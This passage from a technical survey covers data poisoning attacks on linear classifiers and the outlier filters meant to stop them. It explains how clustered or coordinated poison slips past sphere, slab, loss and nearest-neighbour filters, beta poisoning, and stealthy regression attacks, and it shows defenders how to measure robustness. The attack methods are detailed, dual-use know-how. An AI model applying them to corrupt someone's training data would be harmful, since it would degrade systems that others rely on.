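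Tightening the filter to 2 stops this attack, but if the class moves, the filter also discards half of the new genuine examples. It cannot distinguish a real shift in the class from poison, because in both cases a group of left-labelled examples appears closer to the right class than before. Frederickson and colleagues make the same point about their own filter, which would treat any drift in the data as outliers.

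They also suggest that stable learners and outlier filters reinforce each other. If each example has less influence on the model, the attacker has to place poison farther from the clean data to do the same damage, which makes it easier for the filter to catch. They support this with a conceptual diagram but no experiment, and later results on regularisation complicate it.

Poison can shift the class centres, and it can also shift the filter's standard of normality, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. If a nearest-neighbour filter compares each new example with everything it has already accepted, an attacker can submit a series of examples, each slightly less than the threshold distance from the last. The number of examples the attacker can submit then limits how far from the original data the series can reach.

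### Five filters that 3% poison can pass

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied this kind of coordination in 2018 and published the journal version in 2021. They tested attacks on linear classifiers against five filters.

| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Sphere | Examples far from their class centre |
| Slab | Examples far from their class centre along the line joining the two centres |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
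| Principal directions | Examples with a large part outside the few directions that account for most of the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The defender has no trusted data, so they fit each filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Each filter discards the most unusual 5% of each class, and the defender trains on the rest. The attacker adds only 3% poison, so if they split it evenly between the classes, a filter that ranked every poisoned example as more unusual than the genuine ones would remove all of it.

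With these filters in place, the attacks raised the error of an SVM on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, using about 124 poisoned emails. On the IMDB reviews, 750 poisoned reviews raised the error from 12% to 29%. Steinhardt and colleagues had reached 23% on IMDB with the same amount of poison, though against filters that used the true class centres.

Each of the five filters fails for one of two reasons. The nearest-neighbour, principal-direction and loss filters adapt closely to the data, so a small group of examples can change what counts as normal. The sphere and slab filters depend on averages that 3% poison usually moves only a little. An attacker has to keep the poison within their limits, but can still do a lot of damage there.

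### Poison in a cluster looks normal

The nearest-neighbour filter is the simplest to defeat. In the one-feature example, a single point at 200 is far from everything and gets the highest score in the dataset. Six identical points at 200 each have five neighbours at distance zero, so they get the lowest score. Once the cluster is large enough, its distance from the genuine data does not affect the score.

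A cluster can also change the principal directions. This filter keeps just enough directions to account for nearly all of the data's total squared length. Suppose the attacker splits the 124 Enron emails evenly between two positions. The 62 identical emails at one position all add their squared length to the same direction, so the filter is likely to keep it. If it does, those emails lie almost entirely within the kept directions and look ordinary. If the 62 emails had no words in common, they would spread the same total over 62 directions, and the filter would probably drop most of those directions.

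Something similar happens with the loss filter, which trains a first model on all the data. Fitting one strange email barely lowers that model's average loss, but fitting 62 copies of it can lower the average noticeably. The copies then have a low loss, and the filter keeps them.

These are cases of masking, and they depend on the reference data containing the poison. The filter Paudice and colleagues proposed measures distance only to trusted examples, so 62 copies of a bad email are as far from those examples as one copy is. Koh and colleagues did not test a filter of that type, so their results are evidence against filters fitted on unchecked data, but much weaker evidence about filters with a good trusted set.

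### Pulling in concert

The sphere and the slab are harder to fool, so the attacker treats them as fixed limits and looks for the most damaging positions inside. A group of normal-looking examples can do a lot of harm because their effects on the classifier add up. The earlier defence of outlier filters relied on the assumption that such examples can't do much harm, which is roughly true only of a single example.

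If 124 honest mistakes pull a classifier with equal strength in unrelated directions, most of the pulls cancel, and the total is typically about 11 times the pull of one mistake (the square root of 124). The total for 124 poisoned examples that pull in the same direction is 124 times the pull of one, and none of them needs to be more extreme than the honest mistakes. Koh and colleagues likewise say that anomaly detectors suit outliers that arise independently, for instance from measurement noise, and that a defence against poisoning has to allow for coordination.

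When the data has many features, the sphere has to be wide, so an attacker has a lot of room inside it and can place all the poison a full radius from the center in the same direction.

### Why two positions are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that the attacker loses nothing by concentrating the poison. Take any set of poisoned examples that passes the filter and leads the defender to a particular model. There is then another set, no larger than the first, that leads to the same model and occupies at most two positions, one for each label. The theorem covers two-class SVMs and logistic regression, and has two conditions:

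- The feasible set is fixed, so adding poison does not change which examples pass.
- For each label, the feasible set is convex. If two examples pass, so does every point on the straight line between them.

For an SVM, a poisoned example with a margin of at least 1 has no loss and exerts no pull on the weights, so the attacker can drop it. Each remaining example pulls on the weights with a force equal to its label times its features, so the attacker can move them all to their average position without changing the total pull. For example, three left-labelled examples at (3, 0), (2, 3) and (1, −3) exert the same total pull as three copies at (2, 0). The average passes the filter because the feasible set is convex, and it still exerts a pull because an average of margins below 1 is itself below 1. The pulls on the trained model balance as they did before, so training arrives at the same weights.

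In logistic regression, the strength of the pull varies between examples, so the average must give more weight to those that pull harder. The number of copies may then not be a whole number, but it never exceeds the original number of examples.

The sphere and the slab satisfy both conditions if the class centres are fixed. If the poison can move the centres, the first condition fails, so Steinhardt and colleagues allowed the attacker up to four positions. The second condition fails for text because word counts must be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues have to round the counts, which makes the guarantee approximate.

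A defender could exploit the theorem by deleting duplicates, but an attacker could avoid this by varying each copy a little, which would change the pull only slightly. Deleting duplicates would also remove genuine data, particularly spam, which often consists of one message sent many times.

### Low loss does not clear an example

Under hinge loss, the size of an example's loss is a poor guide to its influence, so removing the examples that the trained model fits worst can miss poison. A poisoned email with a score of 0.9 on the side of its label has a loss of only 0.1, yet it contributes the same gradient as it would with a loss of 10. Its gradient becomes zero only when its score reaches 1. A genuine but ambiguous email on the boundary has a loss of 1, so a filter that ranks emails by loss discards it before the poisoned one.

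The loss also depends on which model the defender uses to measure it. A model trained on clean data might put the poisoned email far on the wrong side, but the defender only has a model that has already adapted to the poison. Koh and colleagues exploit this by first picking a model that does badly on new inputs but has a low loss on the training data. They then look for poison that has a low loss under that model and would lead the defender to it.

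### Stronger regularisation can help the attacker

Koh and colleagues found that increasing regularisation, the penalty on large weights, can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning, even though it limits how far any single example can move the model. A model with more freedom can often fit both a small amount of poison and the clean data, but heavy regularisation prevents this, so the poisoned examples continue to shift the model.

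Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first separates the classes, which are centred at −2 and +2, and the rest carry no information. Genuine examples lie about 100 from their class centre. The attacker adds 3% poison, half at (−2, 100) in the first two features with the left label, and half at (2, −100) with the right label. A sphere and a slab based on the true centres would keep all of it, because the poison is no farther from its class centre than a typical genuine example, and its position along the line joining the centres matches its class centre.

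| Penalty on large weights | Pull of the poison | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | none | 2.3% |
| A tenth of the strongest | partial | 2.4% |
| So strong that no example reaches a score of 1 | full | 13% |

These figures assume enough genuine examples for chance variation to average out. With a weak penalty, the first feature alone puts the poisoned examples safely on their own side of the boundary, so they have no influence on it. With the strongest penalty, every example pulls on the boundary at full strength. The genuine examples' pulls along the second feature cancel, but the poisoned examples all pull in the same direction and tilt the boundary. The middle row shows that this particular poison matters only when the penalty is very strong.

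The 2023 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues seems to contradict this, because it found that regularisation dampens poisoning. They mention Koh and colleagues' result but say the two studies can't be compared directly because they make different assumptions about the attacker. The main difference is probably the filter. An attacker who faces no filter can use extreme points, and limiting the weights reduces their effect, but a filter removes those points beforehand. The 2023 defenders also tuned the penalty on trusted data, which should reveal a penalty that is too strong. A defender who raises the penalty as a precaution, without such a test, has no protection against the effect in the table.

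### What the attacker knew

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and filter, and even the test set used to measure the error. A real attacker is unlikely to have all of this, but Koh and colleagues, like Steinhardt and colleagues, prefer to assume the worst. They also point out that an attacker with a specific goal, such as getting every article from one website classified as real news, knows the relevant test inputs because the attacker chose them.

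Access to the test set is probably the least important of the attacker's advantages. The test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so an attacker who wants to raise the overall error can use another sample from that source instead. Koh and colleagues tried an attack without the test data, and it was still strong.

Knowledge of the filter probably matters more. The attacker needs to know which features the defender uses and roughly where the limits lie, and Frederickson and colleagues' experiment shows how completely an attack fails if it exceeds those limits. A substitute dataset was good enough for Xiao and colleagues' attack, but that attack had no filter to pass. An attacker with a substitute dataset could leave a safety margin, but the attack would then do somewhat less damage.

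The error rates of 24% and 29% are therefore best read as the harm a well-informed attacker can do to a linear classifier whose filters rely on unchecked data. They show that a dataset can pass these filters and still be unsafe, but they are not an estimate of what an outsider with a few hundred accounts would achieve.

### Later evidence from malware and regression

Similar filters still do badly in newer tests. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a targeted attack on malware detectors that exploits disagreements between antivirus software and the detectors. Filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class gave only limited protection, as did an ensemble of models trained on five separate parts of the data. With defences in place, the attack's average success rates were still as high as 82% to 87%. The paper attributes this to the poison, which consists of valid program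 files that stay close to normal ones in the features the detectors use.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, extended the trade-off between damage and detectability to models that predict a number instead of a class. Labels in regression are continuous, so an attacker can shift one slightly where an attacker on a classifier would have to flip it. The attacker maximises

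α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

after scaling the two terms so that neither swamps the other. At α = 1 only damage counts, and at α = 0.1 the attacker cares mostly about stealth. The risk term compares the poison with a model trained on clean data. It is lowest for points that miss the clean model's prediction by about one standard deviation of its usual error, which is an ordinary distance for a genuine point.

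This attacker does not know which defence is in use, unlike the one in Koh and colleagues' study. The researchers ran the same attack against several defences on four datasets, covering loan rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. TRIM repeatedly fits a model and keeps the examples with the smallest errors. Huber regression keeps every example but limits the influence of large errors. The third defence was Sever, the gradient filter described earlier.

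The stealthiest attack damaged an undefended model less than the aggressive one did, but most of the defences used against it made predictions worse than no defence at all. Some defences were harmful even against the aggressive attack once poison exceeded about 15% of the training set. Small neural networks showed the same pattern, with worse results overall on the loan data.

Part of this comes from how the researchers set up the test. Poison replaced up to 45% of the training examples, or 82 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. They justify this amount by noting that regression models often learn from large numbers of identical sensors, so an attacker who can compromise one can easily compromise many. As in the table for the one-feature example, a larger number of poisoned examples makes up for a shorter distance. Because the poison went up to 45%, the researchers set the defences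 that need a fixed quota to discard 40% of the data. At low levels of poison, most of what such a defence discards must be genuine, so some of the harm comes from the quota rather than the attack.

TRIM can miss poison even when its quota is correct. In a synthetic example with one feature, the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned examples, and it still began to miss some when poison reached about 24% of the data. They suggest that by then the poison had moved the fitted line so far that genuine points had errors as large as the poisoned ones. TRIM starts from a model trained on all the data, so it has the same weakness as the loss filter.

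Their own defence, BayesClean, has no quota. It fits a Bayesian linear model, which gives each prediction a range of uncertainty as well as a value. It then discards examples that fall outside a band around the prediction, whose width the model learns from the data. Poison that disagrees with the genuine examples widens the band, which presumably keeps the defence from discarding too many genuine points after the poison has moved the fitted line. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison, and better than most of them once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, including against stealthy attacks.

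The only other method with access to trusted data also did well, except on house prices. It had 8 trusted examples there, compared with 48 to 296 on the other datasets, which may be why it failed.

It is hard to tell how much genuine data BayesClean discards. In the experiments, the band extended half a standard deviation either side of the prediction. If genuine errors follow a bell curve, that band would exclude about 62% of the points in clean data, more than the 40% quota of the other defences. The printed rule also compares absolute values, so it would discard a point lying exactly on the fitted line wherever the prediction is well below zero, though the code presumably does something else.

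BayesClean has also not yet been tested against an attacker who knows about it. The stealthy attack tries to keep its poison from being unusual under a model trained on clean data, but its objective doesn't include BayesClean's band. An attacker who knew the rule could try to keep the poison inside the band, and a wider band would leave more room for it.

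## Why the same attack ruins one dataset and barely harms another

Steinhardt and colleagues nearly doubled the error on IMDB reviews with 3% poison, while 30% poison did little damage on handwritten digits, even though the filter had the true class centres both times. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for properties of the data that explain such differences. They dropped the filter and ran four of the best known attacks, including those of Koh and colleagues, with 3% poison. The table shows the most damaging result for an SVM on each dataset. In the Adult dataset, the classifier predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The last two columns are explained below.

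| Dataset | Error before | Rise in error, points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without emails near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

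On any one dataset, the four attacks mostly did about equally well, so the data mattered more than the choice of attack. Error rose by similar amounts with logistic regression. These figures are only lower bounds on the possible damage. On Enron, several attacks did worse when they had more poison. The best possible attack would never do worse with more, because the attacker could make the extra examples harmless.

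A dataset's error before the attack doesn't reliably predict how much damage the attack will do. Adult starts with the highest error, but the attack increases it only slightly. For the last row, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary. This nearly eliminated the initial error, but the dataset was as vulnerable as before. A small number of hard-to-classify genuine emails therefore can't explain why Enron is so easy to poison.

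### Separation, spread and width

Suya and colleagues train the classifier on clean data and measure three quantities on the scale of its weighted sum w·x:

- Separation is the distance between the average positions of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the positions within a class, pooled over both classes.
- Width is the distance between the lowest and highest positions that a valid input can have.

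Doubling the classifier's weights and offset doubles the separation, spread and width without changing any prediction, so only the ratios between them are comparable across datasets. A high ratio of separation to spread means that few genuine examples lie near the boundary. A high ratio of separation to width means that an attacker can't place poison very far beyond the genuine data.

In the running example with one feature, the classes are 4 apart and have a spread of 1, so the ratio of separation to spread is 4. If valid inputs run from −6 to 6, the ratio of separation to the width of that range is 0.33. If they run from −200 to 200, this second ratio falls to 0.01, the same as Enron's.

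Text has a small ratio of separation to width partly because it has so many features. Suppose one useful feature has a weight of 1, a range from 0 to 1, and class averages of 0.2 and 0.8. The separation is 0.6 and the width is 1. Now add 1,000 word counts that have the same average in both classes, each with a weight of 0.01 and a range from 0 to 10. They add nothing to the separation but raise the width to 101, because an attacker can put all the words into one email. The ratio drops from 0.6 to 0.006. For the IMDB reviews, Suya and colleagues computed a ratio of 0.002.

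### The worst attack with one feature

Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack for a simple case. Each input has one feature, whose values follow a bell curve in each class. The two curves have the same spread, and the classes are equally common. The classifier uses hinge loss and a weight of either +1 or −1, so training determines only where the boundary lies and which class is on each side. Valid inputs run from −u to u, and the midpoint between the class means is at least 1 away from either end of that range.

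The best poison then consists of mislabeled points at the two extremes of the valid range, with left-class labels at u and right-class labels at −u. It either shifts the boundary, in which case the attacker does best by putting all the poison at one end, or reverses the classifier, so that each side gets the other side's label. The table applies the theorem to the running example at 3% poison.

| Spread | Valid range | Effect | Error before | Error after |
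|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 to 6 | Boundary moves by 0.12 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | −6 to 6 | Boundary moves by 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 1 | −100 to 100 | Sides swap | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Halving the spread lets the boundary move twice as far, because there are fewer genuine examples near it to limit the shift. The error stays tiny because the boundary also crosses fewer examples as it moves.

The classifier's sides swap if that gives a lower total loss. If the classifier stays the right way round, each poisoned example has a loss of about 1 + u, which adds 0.03 × (1 + u) per clean example. Reversing the classifier removes that loss but raises the average loss on clean data by about 2.92, so reversal gives the lower total once u exceeds about 96. Below that threshold, a wider range doesn't help the attacker, because the gradient of the hinge loss with respect to the offset is the same at any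 distance.

That sharp threshold comes from fixing the weight. A real SVM can reduce the loss on extreme poison by shrinking its weight, without reversing it. The scores of the genuine examples then move closer to the boundary, so a small shift misclassifies more of them. When Suya and colleagues let the weight vary in simulations, the error rose gradually with u once u was large enough. The poison did more harm when the classes had a lower ratio of separation to spread.

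### A bound for any number of features

For data in general, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper limit:

worst-case error ≤ L + ε × ℓ(width)

Here L is the average loss of the clean-data classifier on clean data, ε is the poisoning rate, and ℓ(width) is the loss on an example that lies a full width from the boundary, on the wrong side. For hinge loss, ℓ(width) is 1 + width. The proof assumes that the boundary lies within the valid range, so no valid input is farther from it than the width. Separation and spread affect the first term, because tight classes that lie far apart have a low clean loss.

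With a clean loss of 0.05, a poisoning rate of 0.03 and a width of 4, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.20, so no attack can push the error above 20%. With a width of 100, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 101 = 3.08, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The bound is a simpler version of the one Steinhardt and colleagues derived for filtered data. It uses the clean-data classifier instead of searching for the classifier that gives the lowest bound. The search can make the bound much lower when the width is large. Even a classifier with all its weights at zero, which has a hinge loss of 1 on every example, lowers the bound from 3.08 to 1.03.

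Suya and colleagues ran such a search on two datasets and obtained approximate caps of 20.1% for MNIST 1 against 7 and 34.9% for Dogfish. The best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The caps rank the two datasets correctly, but the gaps between the caps and the attacks are too large to tell whether MNIST is robust or no one has found a strong enough attack.

### Changing one factor at a time

The table at the start shows a correlation across seven datasets, but three are pairs of digits and two are versions of Enron. Experiments that alter a single dataset are better evidence of cause.

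Suya and colleagues let poisoned images of 1s and 7s exceed the normal maximum brightness. At ten times the maximum, the ratio of separation to width fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and poisoning raised the error by 15.6 points instead of 2.4. Such images are not valid, but the genuine images and the clean classifier did not change, so the extra width must have caused the extra damage.

The evidence on spread is less clear. The researchers replaced the images farthest from the boundary with copies of those closest to it. After ten rounds, each replacing 3% of the data, the ratio of separation to spread had dropped from 6.25 to 4.55 and the attack raised the error by 8.1 points. But the ratio of separation to width had also dropped, to 0.12, so either change could explain the increase in error.

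Outlier filters are a practical way to reduce the width. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters raised the ratio of separation to width from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18, but they lowered the error under attack by only six points, from 34.8% to 28.8%. Filtered Enron has twice the ratio of separation to width of unfiltered Dogfish, yet the attack still does about three times as much damage to Enron, so width can't be the only factor.

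The same filters helped much more on MNIST 1 against 7. At 10% poison, they cut the rise in error from 7.7 points to 1.0, although the ratio of separation to width didn't quite double. Limiting the attacker's range seems to help most when the classes are already well separated.

### Weak points in the measurements

The ratios in the table leave out test examples that the clean classifier already gets wrong. Adult's ratio of separation to spread is 9.65 without those examples and 1.45 with them. Enron's is 1.15 with them, so the two datasets look similar when all examples are included. Suya and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that the attack can't turn an existing mistake into a new one. With those examples left out, the ratio predicts how much error an attack will add, but not the total error afterwards. The ratio of separation to width distinguishes the two datasets either way.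 On all examples, it is 0.18 for Adult and 0.01 for Enron.

Enron's low ratio is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a few emails with extreme scores more than any overlap between spam and legitimate mail. If the scores followed two bell curves only 1.15 standard deviations apart, the clean classifier would misclassify about 28% of emails, but it misclassifies only 2.9%. The scores probably have long tails, and the few emails in them inflate the standard deviation.

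Dogfish may be more vulnerable than the table suggests. Its test error rose from 0.8% to 31.8%, while its training error reached only 6.5%. The attackers had access to the test photographs and, with a small dataset and many features, could fit the poison to them. Suya and colleagues therefore used both training and test errors in their main results. Using both gives a better idea of the damage on new photographs, but an attacker who knows which photographs matter could do about as much harm to Dogfish as to Enron.

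### Whether better features help

A defender can often choose the features, and better ones might separate the classes more cleanly. Suya and colleagues tested this on photographs of trucks and ships from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They extracted features with several neural networks, then trained a linear classifier on each set. Deeper networks trained for longer gave higher ratios and less damage, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error.

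The networks had already been trained on trucks and ships. Leaving these out weakened the correlations to −0.66 for separation over spread and −0.90 for separation over width. In *What Distributions are Robust to Poisoning Attacks?*, Suya (2023) calls the findings on features preliminary.

Later results give reason for caution. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked a linear classifier for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using features from a fixed, unpoisoned network. They tested two such networks, one trained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves and the other on a larger collection. The table gives the accuracy lost to 3% poison.

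| Attack | Features from CIFAR-10 | Features from the larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the images | 29.5 points | 39.4 points |
| Images kept close to real ones, direct search | 2.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Images kept close to real ones, search through the features | 12.4 points | 33.5 points |

The first two rows support the idea that width matters. Without a limit, the poisoned images had values about 100 times larger than normal, and restricting those values removed most of the damage. In the third row, Lu and colleagues restored much of the damage by finding harmful feature values, then searching for ordinary-looking images that produced similar ones. A small change to an image can cause a large change in its features, so a defender who measures width has to consider what values the features can take.

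The larger collection gave better accuracy before the attack, 93.0% against 89.7%, but left the classifier more vulnerable to it. Features that give better accuracy are therefore not always safer. The comparison is limited because the two networks also differed in design and number of features. The losses in the third row also depend on how closely the poison had to resemble real images, and a stricter setting reduced them to 6.3 and 21.5 points.

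The ratios are even less reliable when a different kind of neural network is trained on each dataset. Suya and colleagues compared a small network trained on MNIST with a deeper one trained on CIFAR-10. By both ratios, CIFAR-10 should have been harder to poison, but it lost more accuracy than MNIST.

### Support from later work, and a further factor

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) tested how class separation affects poisoning on 1,430 artificial datasets with two features. They attacked small clusters of examples and measured how much poison it took to get half of a cluster misclassified. On average, the attacks needed more poison when the classes were farther apart and had fewer noisy labels. In one dataset with overlapping classes, 3.5% poison was enough for even the hardest cluster. In a well-separated dataset,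 the amount ranged from about 5% to 36%, so a dataset-wide measure can hide large differences between clusters.

For individual clusters, the best predictor of attack difficulty was how much the loss on all clean data has to rise before a classifier misclassifies the cluster. The attack is easy if the decision boundary can bend around the cluster without affecting many other examples. Neither the cluster's size nor the clean classifier's accuracy on it correlated strongly with difficulty.

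Theory also supports the roles of separation and spread. Talwar's guarantee covers mislabelled data, and a similar one covers attackers who also choose the features. If the classes are compact, a plain SVM can tolerate a share of poison proportional to the gap between the boundary and the nearest genuine examples. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) improves on this by giving less weight to examples that create unusual variance in some direction. The tolerable share then no longer shrinks with the gap, as long as the gap stays above a minimum. This result supports the general principle, but the share it guarantees is 1 in 2³², or about one example in four billion, which is too small to use as a safety margin.

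*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) adds the number of features, D, as a factor. Even when a defender limits each example's influence on training, the attacker can make the poisoned examples push the model in the same direction, and this advantage grows with D. Each poisoned example has roughly the effect of √D genuine ones, so the attack becomes a problem when the poisoning rate times √D is well above 1.

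At 3% poison, that product is about 0.2 for Adult, 0.8 for MNIST, 1.4 for Dogfish and 2.1 for Enron. Ranking the datasets by this product gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the damage in the first table. But the number of features can't replace separation as a predictor, because the three pairs of digits have the same number of features and the attack hurt one of them more than twice as much as the others.

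At 1% poison, Hoang's formal theorem applies only with about 1.7 million features and more than 150 billion genuine examples, and it assumes that genuine inputs vary equally in every direction. Hoang's experiments on much smaller datasets still found a trade-off under attack. More features let the model fit more complex patterns but also gave the attacker more opportunity to do damage.

### How a defender can compute the ratios

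The calculation needs trusted data and very little computing power:

1. Train the linear classifier on part of the trusted data and keep its weights w.
2. Compute w·x for the remaining trusted examples. The difference between the two class averages is the separation. For the spread, average the variances of the two classes, weighted by class size, and take the square root.
3. For each feature, multiply the absolute value of its weight by the difference between its highest and lowest permitted values. The sum over all features is the width.

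The third step assumes that each feature has its own limits. If the filter is instead a sphere of radius r around each class centre, the width is the separation plus the product of 2r and the length of w. In the earlier example with 100 features, the centres are 4 apart and the radius is 10. If w has length 1 and points along the line between the centres, the width is 24 and the ratio is 0.17. Adding a slab filter that allows a distance of 2 from each centre along that line reduces the width to 8 and raises the ratio to 0.5. For more complicated filters, the defender must search for the lowest and highest scores among the inputs that pass.

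The permitted values should also come from trusted examples or from the meaning of the feature, because poison in unchecked data can distort all three quantities.

No published cut-off separates safe ratios from dangerous ones. The ratios are most useful for comparing options for the same task and type of classifier, such as two sets of features, or the same data with and without a filter. The defender should also calculate them with and without the examples that the clean classifier gets wrong, because Adult looks very safe on one calculation and ordinary on the other.

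A good ratio for the whole dataset doesn't protect every input. For a single input, Gupta and colleagues' bounds on the number of label changes are more relevant. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) offers another measure, a score for each test input based on how the model's predictions develop during training on clean data.

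## Ambiguous samples: poison placed inside the data

Most of the poison described so far lies at the edge of the data, or as far out as a filter allows. An attacker can also place samples where genuine data are common, or in the gap between two classes. Each sample then has little influence on its own, so the attack depends on the number of samples and the data around them.

### Outvoting the genuine examples

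Suppose a small region contains 10 genuine examples of the right class, and an attacker adds 12 examples there labeled left. Left is now the most common label in the region, so a model flexible enough to follow the local data will classify the whole region as left.

In the one-feature running example, the 10 right-class examples closest to +2 lie between about 1.87 and 2.13. The table compares 12 planted examples in that range with the single example at 200, for both the class-centre classifier and the idealised local learner, which gives each input the most common label around it.

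| Added examples, all with the left label | Error, nearest class centre | Error, local learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One at 200 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| 12 between 1.87 and 2.13 | 2.5% | 7.3% |

The distant example shifts the boundary for every input if the classifier averages, but it changes a local learner's predictions only around 200, where there are no genuine inputs. The 12 nearby examples hardly move the average. They make the local learner misclassify inputs only in the strip they occupy, and to do that they must outnumber the genuine examples there.

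An attacker can need far fewer planted examples to change the classification of one chosen input if that input is ambiguous. Suppose the local learner classifies an input by majority vote among the training examples in a strip 1 wide around it. Around +2, the strip contains about 38 right-class examples and no left-class ones, so the attacker must plant 39 left-class examples. Around 0.1, close to the boundary, it contains about 7 right-class and 5 left-class examples, so 3 are enough.

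A linear classifier cannot change its labels in only one strip. It must either leave its boundary in place and misclassify the planted examples, or move the whole boundary towards them. With 50 left-labelled examples at +2 (a poisoning rate of 25%), an SVM with no penalty on its weights moves its boundary from 0 to 0.71, and its error rises from 2.3% to 5.1%. The same 50 examples at +6 would shrink its weight to zero, so that every input gets the left label. Poison inside the other class can therefore damage a linear classifier, but outliers can damage it more.

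### Beta poisoning

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Hammer and the Nut* whether an attacker needs the nested search described earlier, which repeatedly works out what the defender would learn. Their alternative, beta poisoning, does not use the classifier. It estimates how densely the examples of one class are packed at each point, looks for the densest place, and puts poison samples there with the other class's label. Each poison sample is a weighted mixture of genuine examples from the first class. The attacker needs a separate set of similar data, but not the training set or the trained model.

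They call the approach counter-intuitive. In their two-dimensional illustration, the nested search places the poison in a corner of the plane, far from the dense centre where beta poisoning puts it.

They tested both attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, with 400 training images for pairs of handwritten digits and 300 for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Beta poisoning reduced accuracy about as much as the nested search did, and sometimes more when the classifier had only a weak penalty on large weights. The results were probably similar because pixel limits leave the nested search little room to place poison outside the data. At a poisoning rate of 25%, beta poisoning took about 11 seconds to attack an SVM on digits, compared with two to three minutes for the nested search. Against logistic regression on CIFAR-10, it took 7 to 9 seconds instead of roughly two to five hours.

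The attack works mainly on linear models. *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models* (Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü, 2022) reports that it was ineffective against neural networks, even with other ways of estimating density. A flexible model can presumably bend its boundary around a tight cluster of poison and misclassify only the few inputs that fall inside the cluster.

### What distance filters miss

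In data with many features, a sample at the centre of the other class can look less unusual than a genuine sample. The table uses the earlier example, with 100 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and class centres 4 apart.

| Typical distance | Genuine example | Planted at the other class's centre |
|---|---|---|
| From the centre of the class on its label | 10 | 4 |
| From a trusted example with the same label | 14 | 11 |
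| From its label's centre, along the line joining the centres | about 1 | 4 |
| From other planted samples | – | close to 0 |

A sphere filter and a filter that measures distance to trusted examples both keep the planted sample, because genuine examples are farther away on both measures. Only the slab filter might reject it, because it measures distance along the joining line. The planted samples are also unusually close to one another, but a filter that looks for isolated examples will treat this closeness as evidence that they are normal.

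Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, turned these peculiarities into four defences:

- The proximity defence flags examples whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is too small.
- The neighbourhood comparison finds the most common label among an example's nearest neighbours, then among twice as many, and flags the example if the two differ.
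- The mean-distance defence flags examples that lie too close to the centre of the other class.
- The clustering defence uses the same distance but lets a clustering algorithm choose the cut-off.

They tested the defences on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the poison that the defence caught, and the second is the share of flagged examples that were poison.

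| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 100% / 55% | 98% / 62% | 95% / 39% |
| Mean distance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% |
| Clustering | 100% / 100% | 100% / 95% | 98% / 100% |

Judging by its figures, the neighbourhood comparison discarded about 20% of the genuine images on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100. Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute this to genuine images near the boundary, where the most common label among neighbours can easily change as the neighbourhood grows.

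The near-perfect scores of the other defences are best-case results. The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, and choosing them this way requires knowing which examples are poison. A proximity threshold that is too low misses the poison, and one that is too high discards genuine data. The mean-distance and clustering defences also require knowing which class the poison was placed in. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade their defences to future work.

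### How many neighbours to ask

The neighbourhood comparison works because planted examples in a cluster are the majority in a small neighbourhood but a minority in a larger one. The table shows the labels around one of 12 planted examples that are packed tightly together and surrounded by genuine examples of the other class. The counts include the example itself.

| Neighbourhoods compared | Smaller one, planted to genuine | Larger one, planted to genuine | Do the majorities differ? |
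|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 to 0 | 12 to 8 | No |
| 15 and 30 | 12 to 3 | 12 to 18 | Yes |
| 30 and 60 | 12 to 18 | 12 to 48 | No |

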